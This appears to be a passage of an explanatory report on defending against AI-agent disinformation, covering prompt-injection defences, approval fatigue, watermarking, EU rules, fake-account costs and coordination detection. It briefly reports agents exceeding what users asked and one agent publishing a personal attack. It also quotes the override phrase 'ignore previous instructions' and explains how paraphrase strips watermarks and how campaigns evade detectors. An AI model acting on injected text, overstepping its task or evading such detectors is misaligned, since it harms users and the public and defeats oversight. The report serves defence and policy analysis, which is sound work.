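The newspaper's agent would have to use ordinary websites, where a click may open an article or delete an account. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard et al., 2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen. The planner, which cannot see the screen, writes a plan with many branches in advance, and the quarantined model identifies which branch matches what is on the screen. The agent kept up to 57% of the performance that leading models achieve without this restriction. An attacker still cannot add new actions, but misleading material on the screen can lead the agent to take a branch that the user would not want.

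*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports much better results for browser agents when websites label each part of a page as trusted or untrusted. The user lists the sites whose operators she trusts to do this. A shop would mark its prices as trusted and its customers' reviews as untrusted. SPIDES hides untrusted text from the agent until the agent requests it. After that request, the agent needs the user's approval for any action that could have real consequences.

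Zverev and colleagues tested this on 28 simulated websites with five leading models. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker dictates a model's output whenever the model has read untrusted text. None of the 56 attacks succeeded, and the agents completed between 67.1% and 86.1% of ordinary tasks, depending on the model. With two of the models, agents completed more tasks under SPIDES than under any other set-up, including the one with no defence. This is strong evidence that agents can be protected without halving the number of tasks they complete, provided that website operators add the labels and keep them accurate.

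The labels record who controls a piece of text, not whether it is true. In the simulated websites, articles on trusted sites counted as trusted. If a trusted local news site mistakenly reported that the hospital was closing, SPIDES would let the agent act on the report without asking anyone.

### Checks on memory

A planted claim can do lasting harm if the agent saves it, so some defences screen what enters or leaves an agent's memory. Bhowmik (2026), in *The Price of Safety*, measured what four such checks cost in ordinary conversations with no attack:

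- A filter looked for phrases typical of prompt injection, such as "ignore previous instructions". It never blocked anything.
- A source check blocked anything that did not come from the user. It had nothing to block, because all the test material counted as the user's.
- A model screened each new message before the agent could store it, and blocked 0.4% of them.
- A model judged each memory when the agent retrieved it. It withheld at least one memory from 14.9% of questions, and an audit of 50 withheld memories found a good reason in only two cases.

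None of the checks measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, and all four together added 4.5% to the tokens used. Memory checks therefore seem to add little overhead, but the study included no attacks, so it did not test whether they work. A phrase filter would catch a crude instruction on the planted page but not the sentence "The council has voted to close the hospital." A strict source check would keep out that sentence, but also everything else the agent learned from the web. A newspaper would do better to save the source with each memory, so that an editor who discovers the error can delete everything that came from the same page.

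### Approval fatigue

Designs such as SPIDES leave doubtful cases to a person. SPIDES needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. Zverev and colleagues assumed an ideal user who always recognises an unsafe request, but real users are less reliable. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes approval fatigue, in which people who must approve many actions stop paying close attention. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users of its coding agent approve 97% of permission prompts.

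Most of those prompts probably concern safe commands, so a high approval rate does not prove carelessness. A trial with dangerous commands provides better evidence. *Approval is not oversight* (Unless, 2026) reports that Anthropic found paid testers caught 13.6% of them, while an automated check caught 89%. The software blog Hyrax adds that the testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic released the figures while making automated review the default, and it promotes that feature as a way to get more work done. It may therefore have had a commercial reason to make human review look bad, though Unless thinks it had none. Paid testers may also care less about damage than people working on their own files.

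*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) found in a separate experiment that people did better, but those who approved actions case by case still allowed 40.3% of the ones that went beyond what the user had authorised. In an initial sample of 94 people, policies that participants wrote in advance blocked 25 percentage points less overreach than case-by-case approval.

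Fatigue also leads people to turn off approval prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without asking, in some cases to avoid hundreds of prompts per session. In 31 of the reports, the prompt showed a command without making its effect clear. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) also criticises prompts that ask "Allow this action?" with no context.

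Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of automated systems also wears down the skills that good oversight requires. They want developers to build in support for the reviewer instead of telling users to double-check. The paper does not test these claims, but its proposal applies the first principle of security by design, that the burden should not fall on the customer alone.

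This evidence suggests that the newspaper should rely on one careful decision rather than many quick ones. An editor could review the whole bulletin once a night, with the source beside each item and a warning where only one page supports a claim. Hyrax reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans, compared with 3% of individual prompts. People may read plans more closely, or plans may contain more to disagree with. Replacing the editor with an automated reviewer would be a mistake here because, although a classifier can recognise a command that deletes files, a false report of a council vote looks just like a true one.

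Requiring the operator's approval before publishing could have prevented the agent's attack on Scott Shambaugh, if the operator was telling the truth about not having read the post. But even a careful operator has to set permissions to match the task. Software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described agents that did more than they were asked to do while staying within their permissions. An agent that is allowed to post to a blog can post a personal attack as easily as a bug report.

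### What agent makers disclose

An operator choosing an agent needs to know which of these controls the agent has. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information about each of the 30 products in their index. As of the end of 2025, they found no public information for 135 of the 240 entries.

| Control or test | Products with public documentation, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| A way to pause or stop the agent | 20 |
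| Detailed records of the agent's actions | 10 |
| Isolation from the rest of the computer | 9 |
| Defences against prompt injection | 7 |
| Results of the maker's own safety tests | 5 |
| Testing by an outside party | 3 |

Staufer and colleagues read public material and did not test the products, so a control may exist even where they found no document describing it. They gave the companies four weeks to correct the entries, but only four companies replied in substance. Still, a customer cannot rely on an undocumented control, and four products that can run without supervision had no documented way to stop them.

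Agents that asked for approval did so only for certain actions. Some browser agents asked before logins and payments, and some coding agents asked before editing files or running commands. These examples do not include publishing, so operators who worry about false posts may have to set up that approval themselves. Tools for building business agents were generally not secure by default, because they offered safeguards as optional modules that customers had to add.

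### Controls a deceiver can leave out

These controls depend on an operator who wants them. Someone spreading disinformation can run a downloaded model in their own agent program, give it every password it needs and leave out the approval step. They can do much the same with a hosted model. The model's maker can still refuse requests and close their account, but it cannot make their program check its sources. Staufer and colleagues found that the agent framework's code is public for seven of the 30 products, so they could also take one of those frameworks and remove any controls they don't want. A company that runs the whole agent on its own servers could impose a posting limit that customers cannot switch off, but this would hinder them only until they moved to another agent.

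Controls in an agent help it do what its operator wants, so they protect the public only when the operator is honest. Dishonest operators may keep some controls because they find them useful. Defences against prompt injection would stop a rival or an investigator from hijacking their fake accounts, and logs would help them report to clients. In the operation that Anthropic linked to the People's Mojahedin Organization of Iran, a human committee approved the content before it went out.

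## Marks and labels on AI-generated content

An operator who removes every control from an agent still needs readers to believe what it publishes. Makers of AI systems can help those readers by marking their systems' output with signed metadata, watermarks or visible labels. These marks indicate where content came from, but not whether it is true. An AI-written notice about hospital visiting hours may be accurate, while a genuine photograph of a locked hospital door may mislead because it is ten years old.

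### Signed metadata

Metadata is information that a file carries alongside its content, such as the date of a photograph. The main standard for signing it is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, the industry group behind it. A camera, editing program or AI system first writes a record of what it did. It then calculates a short number, called a hash, that would change if anyone altered the content, and signs the record and the hash with a secret key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key.

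A valid signature shows who vouched for the record and that nobody has changed the file since. This helps against forgery because someone who fakes a photograph and credits it to a newspaper cannot sign it with the newspaper's key. The European Broadcasting Union (2025) lists the BBC and Canada's public broadcaster among the standard's supporters.

A signature on an image does not show that the scene was real or that the caption is right. An AI system's signature is also easy to misread. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the credential that Claude attaches to a file records that Claude made or processed it. Someone could therefore have an AI tool process a genuine photograph and then cite the mark as evidence that the photograph is fake.

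Signed metadata is also easy to lose. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* warns that taking a screenshot, converting the format or re-saving the file can strip it. Text that someone pastes into a post has no file to carry metadata.

### How a watermark works

A watermark is part of the content. In an image, software changes many pixels slightly, in ways that people don't notice but a detector can find. A text watermark has to be a pattern in the choice of words.

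A language model often has several good candidates for the next word. Stan (2026), in *Claude watermark marks more than the EU AI Act asks*, describes a simple method in which a secret key splits the candidates into two groups and the software nudges the model towards one group. In the sentence "The council will meet on Tuesday to ... the future of the hospital", the candidates might be "discuss", "debate", "review" and "consider", and the key might favour "debate" and "review". If the split also depends on the preceding words, the key will favour a different set of words at the next choice, so readers won't see the same words again and again.

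A writer without the key would pick a favoured word about half the time. If the nudge raises that to 60%, a detector with the key can count the favoured words and calculate how likely that total would be by chance.

| Word choices in the text | Favoured words in typical marked text | Chance that unmarked text has at least as many |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 18 | 18% |
| 200 | 120 | 0.3% |
| 1,000 | 600 | Less than one in a billion |

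Even a false-alarm rate of 0.3% can be too high. If a platform set its cut-off at 120 favoured words and tested a million human-written texts with 200 word choices each, it would wrongly flag about 3,000 of them. A higher cut-off would produce fewer false alarms but miss more marked text.

Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a method from Google DeepMind. A model normally uses a random number to choose between good candidates for the next word. SynthID-Text instead bases the choice on a key and the preceding few words. Anthropic reports that this had no effect on quality in its own tests, and Google DeepMind found no significant difference between users' ratings of watermarked and unwatermarked Gemini answers.

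A detector for this watermark can estimate how likely it is that Claude was involved in a text. It cannot recognise another company's watermark or confirm that a person wrote an unmarked text. Passages with few acceptable wordings, such as the title of a book, can carry little of the mark. Stan objected that Claude would mark even text it had only proofread, but Anthropic explained the next day that a light edit leaves Claude so few words to choose that the mark may be too weak to detect. A translation by Claude does carry the mark, because Claude chooses every word. The mark could therefore appear in a reporter's accurate article that Claude translated, but not in disinformation that a person wrote by hand.

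### What survives editing

A text watermark survives copying and pasting, but rewriting weakens it. If an editor without the key replaced half the words in the example above, the share of favoured words would fall from 60% to about 55%. Unmarked text with 1,000 word choices would reach that share only about 0.1% of the time, so the mark would still be fairly clear. With 200 choices, unmarked text would reach it about 9% of the time, so the evidence would be weak. The share could fall further, because replacing one word can also change which words the key favours next.

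A complete paraphrase, or a translation by a system with no watermark, would bring the share back to about half. The AI researcher Sebastian Raschka points out that someone trying to remove the mark does not know which words carry it, and so would have to change many words and might make the text worse. That is probably a small obstacle for a propagandist, since a downloaded model can do the rewriting.

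Watermarks in images should be harder to lose than metadata. The European Union's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues, 2026) commits companies that sign it to use marks that withstand compression, cropping, screenshots, and printing and scanning, as far as is technically feasible. For text, the list includes paraphrase and translation. The code sets these requirements but does not report whether any marks meet them. No recognised benchmark exists yet, so each company may use its own tests to show compliance. Companies must also test for deliberate attacks, including copying a mark onto content their system did not make.

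### Short posts and downloaded models

Short social media posts are the hardest content to mark. A post of 40 words has no file metadata and few word choices that could carry a watermark. The code requires a watermark only on text longer than 200 tokens, which is about 150 words according to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109*. A detector has much more text to analyze when an operator fills invented news sites with long articles, as the French agency LKM Company did, than when a persona leaves short comments in a gardening group.

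An investigator might overcome this by pooling an account's posts. Anthropic's supported models watermark all the text they generate, so 40 posts with 30 word choices each would give a detector 1,200 choices to examine. The investigator would need access to the detector, and all the posts would have to come from the same company's models.

Open-weight models are even harder to mark, because the program that runs a model adds this kind of watermark as it picks each word. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can use a program that leaves the watermark out, and they have no reason to sign their files. The Iranian and Chinese campaigns that US officials described in September used such models, so rules on marking would probably have done little to expose them. For open-source models, the code of practice accepts a note in the documentation asking users not to remove marks.

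Watermarking has gaps even in hosted models. With several older Claude models, the watermark may be unreliable if a developer changes the settings that control how the model picks words.

### Whether platforms show the marks

Few readers will run a detector themselves, so most depend on platforms to read the marks and display a label. In October 2025 Indicator, an online publication about digital deception, tested how often platforms do this by publishing 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest had the highest rate, at 55%. Google and Meta often failed to label content from their own AI tools, and TikTok labelled only videos made with its own tool.

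Some of these failures were by choice. Andy Parsons of Adobe, who helps lead work on C2PA, told Indicator that many platforms read the metadata but sometimes use it only internally.

Indicator repeated the test in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. Indicator's *AI labeling is still very much a work in progress* reports that LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67%, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images (14%) and was the only platform that had not improved. Labelling depended heavily on which tool had made the content. *AI disclosure on social media a work in progress*, from the news industry standards body IPTC, reports that LinkedIn, Pinterest and YouTube labelled everything from OpenAI's models. Meta did not seem to add C2PA metadata to the output of its own meta.ai tool, although the company sits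 on the C2PA steering committee.

These figures show how platforms treat content from mainstream tools when nobody tries to hide its origin, so they would probably label a deceiver's posts less often. Neither audit covered text, and both took place before the EU's marking rules took effect.

Readers who want to check whether content is AI-generated have had trouble too. In August 2026, Indicator's *AI generators are now required to offer detection tools* looked for public detectors from 13 companies and found none from seven of them. Among the other six, only one company had a detector that identified every test image from its own generator.

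### Whether labels change what readers believe

Readers may notice a label and still accept the message. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) showed 1,601 Americans a message written by GPT-4o in support of one of four policies, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an expert AI model had written it, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about the author.

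Nearly 95% of those who saw the AI label believed it, but the label made no significant difference to their views. On average, the messages raised support for the policy by 9.7 points on a 100-point scale. The estimated difference between the AI label and no label was 0.1 points, with a 95% interval from a 1.7-point smaller effect to a 2.0-point larger one. The label might therefore have reduced the effect slightly, but probably by less than a fifth. Older participants were an exception: the messages moved them about 3 points less when the label named an AI instead of a human expert. Labels also had no significant effect on how accurate people thought the message was or on whether they said they would share it.

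This experiment is weak evidence about labels on disinformation. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors and chosen policies on which few people had firm opinions. The word "expert" may also have made the AI sound more trustworthy. Unlike the labels in the experiment, a label on a persona would reveal that the retired nurse in the gardening group does not exist. Learning that a speaker has a hidden motive may matter more than learning that the speaker is a machine, since a warning about political bias did make ChatGPT less persuasive.

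Earlier studies gave mixed results. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people rated arguments labelled as AI-written significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written. This does not necessarily contradict the newer result, because people can rate an argument poorly and still move towards its conclusion. Gallegos and colleagues also cite Altay and Gilardi, who found that people distrust headlines labelled as AI-generated even when the headlines are true or a person wrote them. Labels may therefore hurt honest publishers who disclose their use of AI.

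The evidence on sharing is also unsettled. Uuk reports that Walter Pasquarelli of the University of Cambridge cites evidence that engagement drops significantly once people know that media is AI-generated. Gallegos and colleagues studied only text and asked only about intentions, so both findings could be right.

Labels could also make readers trust unlabelled posts too much, which psychologists call the implied truth effect. When Gallegos and colleagues showed participants a message without naming its author, 39% thought a person had written it, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. Most participants therefore did not assume that a person had written the unlabelled message. But each participant saw only one message, and someone scrolling through a feed with many labels might start to treat a missing label as a sign of authenticity.

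The audits suggest that a missing label is weak evidence that an image is genuine. Suppose 30% of the images in a feed are AI-generated and the platform never labels a genuine one by mistake. If it labels a third of the AI images, 22% of the unlabelled images will still be AI-generated. That share would be 12% if the platform labelled 67% of the AI images, the best rate in the March audit, and 27% at Instagram's rate. A missing label does nothing to rule out an image from a deceiver whose tool adds no marks, because that image would never get an automatic label. To measure undeserved trust in unlabelled posts directly, researchers could show two groups the same unlabelled posts, surround them with labelled posts for only one group, and compare what each group believed.

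### What EU law requires

Makers of AI systems once had commercial reasons not to mark text. Search Engine Journal reports that OpenAI dropped its watermarking plans in 2024 after almost 30% of surveyed ChatGPT users said they would use ChatGPT less if it watermarked its text. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires marking. It assigns some duties to providers, who develop AI systems and offer them under their own name, and others to deployers, who use the systems professionally. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) describes four duties.

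| Duty | Who must act | Applies from | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design AI systems so that people know they are dealing with AI | Provider | 2 August 2026 | The AI is obvious |
| Give output a machine-readable mark and make it detectable | Provider | 2 August 2026 for new systems, 2 December 2026 for older ones | Standard editing, such as grammar correction |
| Tell people when a system reads their emotions or sorts them by biometric traits | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Some police uses |
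| Label deepfakes and AI-written text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Deployer | 2 August 2026 | Text with human review and editorial responsibility; lighter rules for art and satire |

Only the deadline for older systems changed in 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), an amending law called the AI Omnibus gave providers of systems already on the market four extra months to comply with the marking duty. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) reports that this period ended on 2 December. A provider that does not mark its output can now be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

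The code of practice is a voluntary way to comply with the marking and labelling duties. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, and Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI and Anthropic had signed the part for providers. Images, audio and video generally need both signed metadata and a watermark, while plain text needs only the watermark. Companies must offer detectors free of charge, but they may limit access to text detectors to verified experts, such as fact-checkers and researchers, because the results can be misleading. By 2 February 2027 they must also make their watermark detectors work together, so that a reader does not have to try each company's tool.

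Under these duties, the town newspaper would have to label its nightly bulletin if its agent published it without review. It would not need a label if an editor reviewed the bulletin and the newspaper took responsibility for it, even if AI had written every word. This exception seems reasonable, since the review does more for readers than a label would. A deceiver who published under invented bylines could try to claim the same exception, but would struggle to show that anyone had taken editorial responsibility.

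Two other limits matter more for disinformation. A private person who posts deepfakes on social media for purely personal reasons has no duty to label them, although the provider must still mark them. Platforms have no duty under the Act to preserve or display marks on content that other people made. The European Commission only "strongly" encourages them to do so, so the weakness that Indicator found largely remains.

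### Rules for content and rules for conduct

An agent can help deceive people without producing anything that needs a mark. It can make a false story look popular by opening accounts, joining a local group, following its members and "liking" other personas' posts. The Commission's guidelines exempt actions without AI-generated content, such as a web request, from the marking duty. In a commentary on the draft guidelines, Conventus Law notes that the AI Act never uses the word "agent" and that the Commission considered adding rules about agents but decided against it.

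The best reply to this criticism is that the first duty in the table does cover conduct. The guidelines require providers to design agents that disclose that they are artificial and on whose behalf they are acting. A provider that cannot predict whether its agent will deal with people must design it to make these disclosures wherever such contact is reasonably likely. The guidelines list social media bots among the systems this duty covers. If the retired nurse had to introduce herself as an AI agent working for a political consultancy, the deception would fail even if no one detected a watermark. Uuk reports that, according to the Commission's help desk, the Act's definition of an AI system already includes agents, and its bans on harmful manipulation may require safeguards in how agents are designed.

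This is a good answer for agents from established companies, but it has gaps. The guidelines describe an interaction as a two-way exchange, so a fake "like" probably would not count. They are also not binding, and the European Commission's *Approval of the content of the draft Communication from the Commission* (2026) states that they will apply only after formal adoption in all EU languages. Most importantly, someone who builds an agent from a downloaded model and puts it into service under his own name becomes its provider, so he must make it disclose that it is an AI. If he is running a covert campaign, he will ignore that duty, and regulators cannot fine him until someone identifies him.

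## Account checks and the detection of coordinated accounts

People who spread disinformation and ignore the rules on marking AI content still need social media accounts. Platforms decide who may open an account and can close it later, so they can make fake accounts more expensive and remove groups of accounts that secretly act together.

### What a fake account costs

Most platforms text a code to each new user's phone number. Dealers get around this check by running banks of thousands of SIM cards and selling the codes they receive. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), published in *Science*, introduced the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the daily price of a code for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025.

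| Country of the phone number | Average price of one code | Cost of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | $0.08 | $80 |
| UK | $0.10 | $100 |
| US | $0.26 | $260 |
| Australia | $3.24 | $3,240 |
| Japan | $4.93 | $4,930 |

SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, and buyers there must show photo ID. Account prices also depend on the platform. The worldwide average was 10 cents for X and Instagram, 11 cents for TikTok, 89 cents for Telegram and $1.02 for WhatsApp. WhatsApp told The Jerusalem Post that it also screens users with "technical and behavioral signals", which may be one reason its accounts cost more.

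Some verification codes don't work, mainly because platforms have learned to block virtual phone numbers. When the Cambridge researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, they succeeded 21% of the time with one large dealer and over 90% of the time with another. If a buyer also pays for failed attempts, 1,000 working accounts at the average US price would cost about $1,240 from the first dealer and less than $290 from the second.

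A well-funded campaign could afford even the Japanese price. In the first example of the four-factor model, 1,000 accounts swayed 800 people. The codes for those accounts would cost 10 cents per person swayed at the Russian price and about $6 at the Japanese one.

Operators can often register accounts in whichever country is cheaper. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the research, notes that a Facebook account registered in Russia can post about US elections without most users noticing. WhatsApp and Telegram show an account's phone number, so operators on those platforms need local numbers. In the 30 days before 61 national elections, prices rose by an average of 15% on WhatsApp and 12% on Telegram. The researchers found no link between prices and elections on Facebook or Instagram. They attribute the rises to influence operations, which is plausible, although the prices don't show who was buying.

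Governments can restrict the supply of phone numbers. Dealers stopped selling codes for Russian numbers in September 2025, after Russia banned people from registering accounts for others. They kept selling numbers from other countries, so buyers may respond to a ban in one country by simply switching to the next cheapest country's numbers. The UK outlawed SIM farms in April 2025, and the index should show whether British prices rise once the law takes effect.

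Platforms can also make it harder to open accounts in bulk. *Social Media Manipulation for Sale* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Haiduchyk and Smolts, 2026), a report from the NATO Strategic Communications Centre of Excellence, describes a test of software that opens accounts automatically. The software opened accounts on TikTok and YouTube without having to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots. X and Instagram required CAPTCHAs, but paid services solve them. Facebook and Bluesky suspended the accounts immediately, which shows that a large platform can block at least simple automation.

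### Proving that a user is a person

A phone number is weak evidence of a person, since one dealer can hold thousands. Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024), in *Personhood credentials*, propose a digital credential that proves its holder is a distinct person without revealing who. Suppose the town with the threatened hospital has an online forum that accepts these credentials:

1. An issuer, such as a government office, checks a resident in person or examines a physical document. It gives her one credential, which she keeps on her phone.
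2. When she joins the forum, her phone sends a zero-knowledge proof. This is a cryptographic method of showing that she holds a valid credential without showing which one.
3. The forum receives a pseudonym that stays the same whenever she returns. Other sites receive different pseudonyms, and nobody can connect them through the credential, even if the sites and the issuer pool their records.

A user banned from the forum cannot simply come back under a new name. Someone who wants 1,000 personas there needs credentials from 1,000 people, or from fewer if the forum accepts several issuers and one person can get a credential from each.

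The design assumes that an AI system cannot pass as a person offline and that nobody can break the cryptography. It does not stop a verified person from letting an agent write her posts. Adler and colleagues suggest that sites look for signs of this, such as an account that is active at all hours.

The best-known system is World, co-founded by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman. According to Axios' *Sam Altman's "proof of human" company pushes into mainstream services* (2026), each company that uses World chooses whether users must take a selfie, submit a government ID or have their iris scanned by a device called an orb. The selfie is probably the weakest check, since AI can produce lifelike faces and video.

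*Gazing Into Sam Altman's Orb Now Proves You're Human on Tinder* reports that, according to the company behind World, 18 million people have verified themselves with an orb, up from 12 million a year earlier. The current total is about 0.2% of the world's population. Several governments have investigated the company over suspected breaches of data protection law.

Tinder has extended a Japanese pilot of World to the US. Mobile ID World's *World ID Verified-Human Badge Goes Global on Tinder* explains that the dating app receives proof that a user is a unique person, but not the user's iris data, and promotes verified users' profiles for free. Zoom plans to use World against deepfake impersonation on video calls. These uses concern dealings between individuals, so they will not show whether credentials hinder a political campaign. A social platform would be a better test. Biometric Update's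 *Reddit considers World for proof of personhood, age verification* reported in 2025 that Reddit was in talks with the company behind World. Reddit's chief executive had earlier said the site would need to know whether users were human, but never their names.

### Rented identities and excluded people

A campaign can also pay real people for their credentials. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) studied Idena, a blockchain network that tried to give each person one account. Every one to three weeks, all participants solved picture puzzles at the same moment, which made it hard for anyone to keep more than two or three accounts. The puzzles kept bots out during the study period, August 2019 to May 2022. But by the end of that period, 23 operators controlled at least 40% of the accounts, usually by paying people to solve the puzzles and hand over their keys.

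Idena's participants earned rewards worth as little as $2 to $14 a round. If a propagandist had to match those sums, renting 1,000 identities would cost $2,000 to $14,000 every few weeks, while 1,000 codes at the Russian price are a one-time cost of $80. The propagandist would also have to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might expose the operation. Personhood credentials could make a large swarm much more expensive, but a state could still afford one.

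A government that runs influence operations might not need to rent credentials for its personas, because it could issue them itself. Adler and colleagues warn that an issuer could create fraudulent credentials for its own purposes. Platforms would have to decide which governments to trust, and the people of an untrusted country could lose access because of what their government did.

About 850 million people have no official identity document, so a system based on government ID would exclude them at first. A real-name rule could also expose dissidents to arrest. A credential that hides the holder's name would avoid this, but a hostile government could refuse to issue them one, and readers might then dismiss their unverified posts as fake. Some people may also stay silent because they don't believe the system is anonymous. This fear is reasonable, since the credential cannot protect them from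 other kinds of tracking.

Adler and colleagues think exclusion is less likely if credentials are optional. But a swarm could then use unverified accounts, and readers would have to notice which posts lacked a badge, a burden that security by design is meant to keep off users. A platform could instead let everyone post but ignore likes from unverified accounts when it decides what to promote. That would protect anonymous speech better than banning those accounts, although people without credentials would have less influence over what others see.

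### Tying an agent to its operator

Honest operators need a way to show that an account is run by an agent and that they are responsible for it. Agents often act through their users' logins, so a website cannot tell whether the user or the agent acted. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) recommends giving the agent a digital token that names both the user and the agent. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) adds that an outsider should be able to check that the agent has permission for what it is doing. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that these credentials expire and that agents be unable to transfer them.

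If the town newspaper's agent carried such a credential, a platform could trace a false bulletin to the newspaper and suspend the agent until someone fixed the fault. An identifier could also have led Scott Shambaugh to the operator of the agent that attacked him, but it would not have prevented either post. *AI Identity* (2026) notes that an attacker can still manipulate an agent that has correctly identified itself. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) warns that someone could steal an identifier or use it to target a particular agent.

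People who use agents to deceive will not register them if the agents can log in as ordinary users. Agent identifiers therefore restrain these people only on a platform that requires every account to belong to a verified person or an identified agent. Personhood credentials could be used both to verify people and to identify agents. Adler and colleagues suggest that a verified person could vouch for her agents, which would let a platform detect that 50 agents had the same owner without learning her name.

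These identifiers are still at an early stage. Axios reports that the technology companies Okta and Vercel are working with World on tools to confirm that a person approved an agent's action. Mittelsteadt, Kraprayoon and colleagues (2026), who study cyberattacks by agents, urge governments and companies to agree on common standards before incompatible private ones become established.

### How coordination detection works

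Once accounts are open, a platform can look for groups that behave too similarly to be independent. The usual method has five steps:

1. Choose a trace that accounts leave when they work together, such as sharing the same link, posting at the same time or using similar words.
2. Count the matches between every pair of accounts.
3. Adjust the count for how much each account posts.
4. Draw a network in which each account is a point and stronger matches make stronger ties.
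5. Flag accounts with stronger ties than chance is likely to produce.

The third step corrects for accounts that match often by chance because they post a lot. *TeleTwin* divides the number of matches by the square root of the product of the two accounts' post counts. Suppose two news outlets publish 1,000 posts each and 50 of them match. Their tie is 50 ÷ √(1,000 × 1,000) = 0.05. Two campaign accounts with 40 posts each and 20 matches have a tie of 0.5, which is ten times as strong.

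If two accounts each post in ten of the 720 two-minute periods in a day, chosen independently and at random, the chance that five or more of those periods coincide is about 1 in 26 million. But 10,000 accounts form about 50 million pairs, so about two pairs would match this closely every day by chance. Real people also don't post at random. Thousands may react to the same goal or explosion within a minute, so investigators need to find larger clusters or patterns that last.

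### Tests on agent-written campaigns

Agents can weaken the traces of coordination by rewriting every message, posting at irregular times and leaving out links. *LLM Agents Make Collective Belief Dynamics Programmable* (2026) points out that individual messages can then look ordinary, so a campaign is visible only in the overall pattern of messages.

*TeleTwin* measured how much protection is left. The study inserted groups of 5 to 20 invented channels into a dataset of posts from 195 real Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in English and Russian. The invented channels mixed ordinary posts with fictional stories written by a language model, and nothing appeared on Telegram. The table shows how well each detector ranked campaign channels above ordinary ones. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

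| Trace | Score when the campaign leaves it | Score when the campaign disguises it |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 1.00 | 0.36 to 0.53, with each post reworded |
| Same link | 1.00 | No useful information, with no links |
| Same time | 0.95 to 0.97 | 0.42 to 0.54, with posts spread over six hours |
| Similar words | 0.86 to 0.93, for reworded stories with distinctive names | 0.74 to 0.80, for vague stories without such names |
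| Similar meaning | 1.00, with four campaign posts per channel a day | 0.87 to 0.94, with one vague post a day |

The detector for similar meaning converts each post into numbers that represent its meaning, so it can compare posts across languages. It found campaigns that reworded every post and campaigns in which half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English. To make the similarity harder to detect, the operators had to make their claims vaguer and publish a quarter as many, so detection can limit a campaign even when it fails to catch it.

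Although the detector scored 0.87 against the quiet campaigns, an analyst who checked the ten channels it ranked as most suspicious would have found at most one campaign channel. When set to catch 80% of the campaign channels, the meaning detector wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of ordinary channels against busy campaigns, but 16.6% against a quiet campaign in which each channel wrote in its own voice.

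On a large platform, both rates would be a problem. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to a campaign and the same rates apply. The detector would catch 80 of the 100, but it would also flag about 300 innocent accounts if the campaign is busy and about 16,600 if it is quiet.

Error rates also differed between political groups. In the quiet campaign, the meaning detector flagged 27% of channels aligned with Iran, 2% of Palestinian and Arab channels and no Israeli ones. The detector for similar words, tested during the war with Iran, flagged 62.5% of Israeli channels and 8% of Palestinian and Arab ones. These figures are rough because there were only eight Israeli channels. Still, an automatic ban based on either detector could silence one side of a debate.

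Detection failed when the researchers put campaigns into a simulated Telegram where language models also ran the ordinary channels. The best scores were only around 0.6, mainly because the simulated channels resembled one another about 40 times as much as real ones did. Accounts on real platforms could also become more alike as more honest users write with AI.

*Topological collapse of higher-order interactions bottlenecks collective intelligence in AI agent societies* (2026) seems to report better results. It looked for coordinated fake accounts among 174,458 AI agents and flagged 66.1% of the agents. A manual check of 200 flagged accounts found that 94% of the flags were correct. But the check did not include unflagged accounts, so it does not measure what share of fake accounts the method caught or what share of genuine accounts it flagged.

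Most of those flags are also weak evidence of coordination. One test flagged 98,504 agents for publishing several posts less than a second apart. This shows that the accounts were automated, which they were all supposed to be. The only test that required several agents to act together looked for groups posting in the same thread within five seconds, and it flagged 27.

Several signals may still reveal coordinated accounts when wording and timing do not. In the simulation by Orlando and colleagues, campaign agents re-shared the same posts and formed dense networks, which new wording alone would not hide. *TeleTwin* recommends looking at an account's history, its changing position in the network and who influences whom. A swarm could learn to disguise these signals too, but its agents would have to boost one another less or spend longer building believable histories.

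### Telling a swarm from a grassroots campaign

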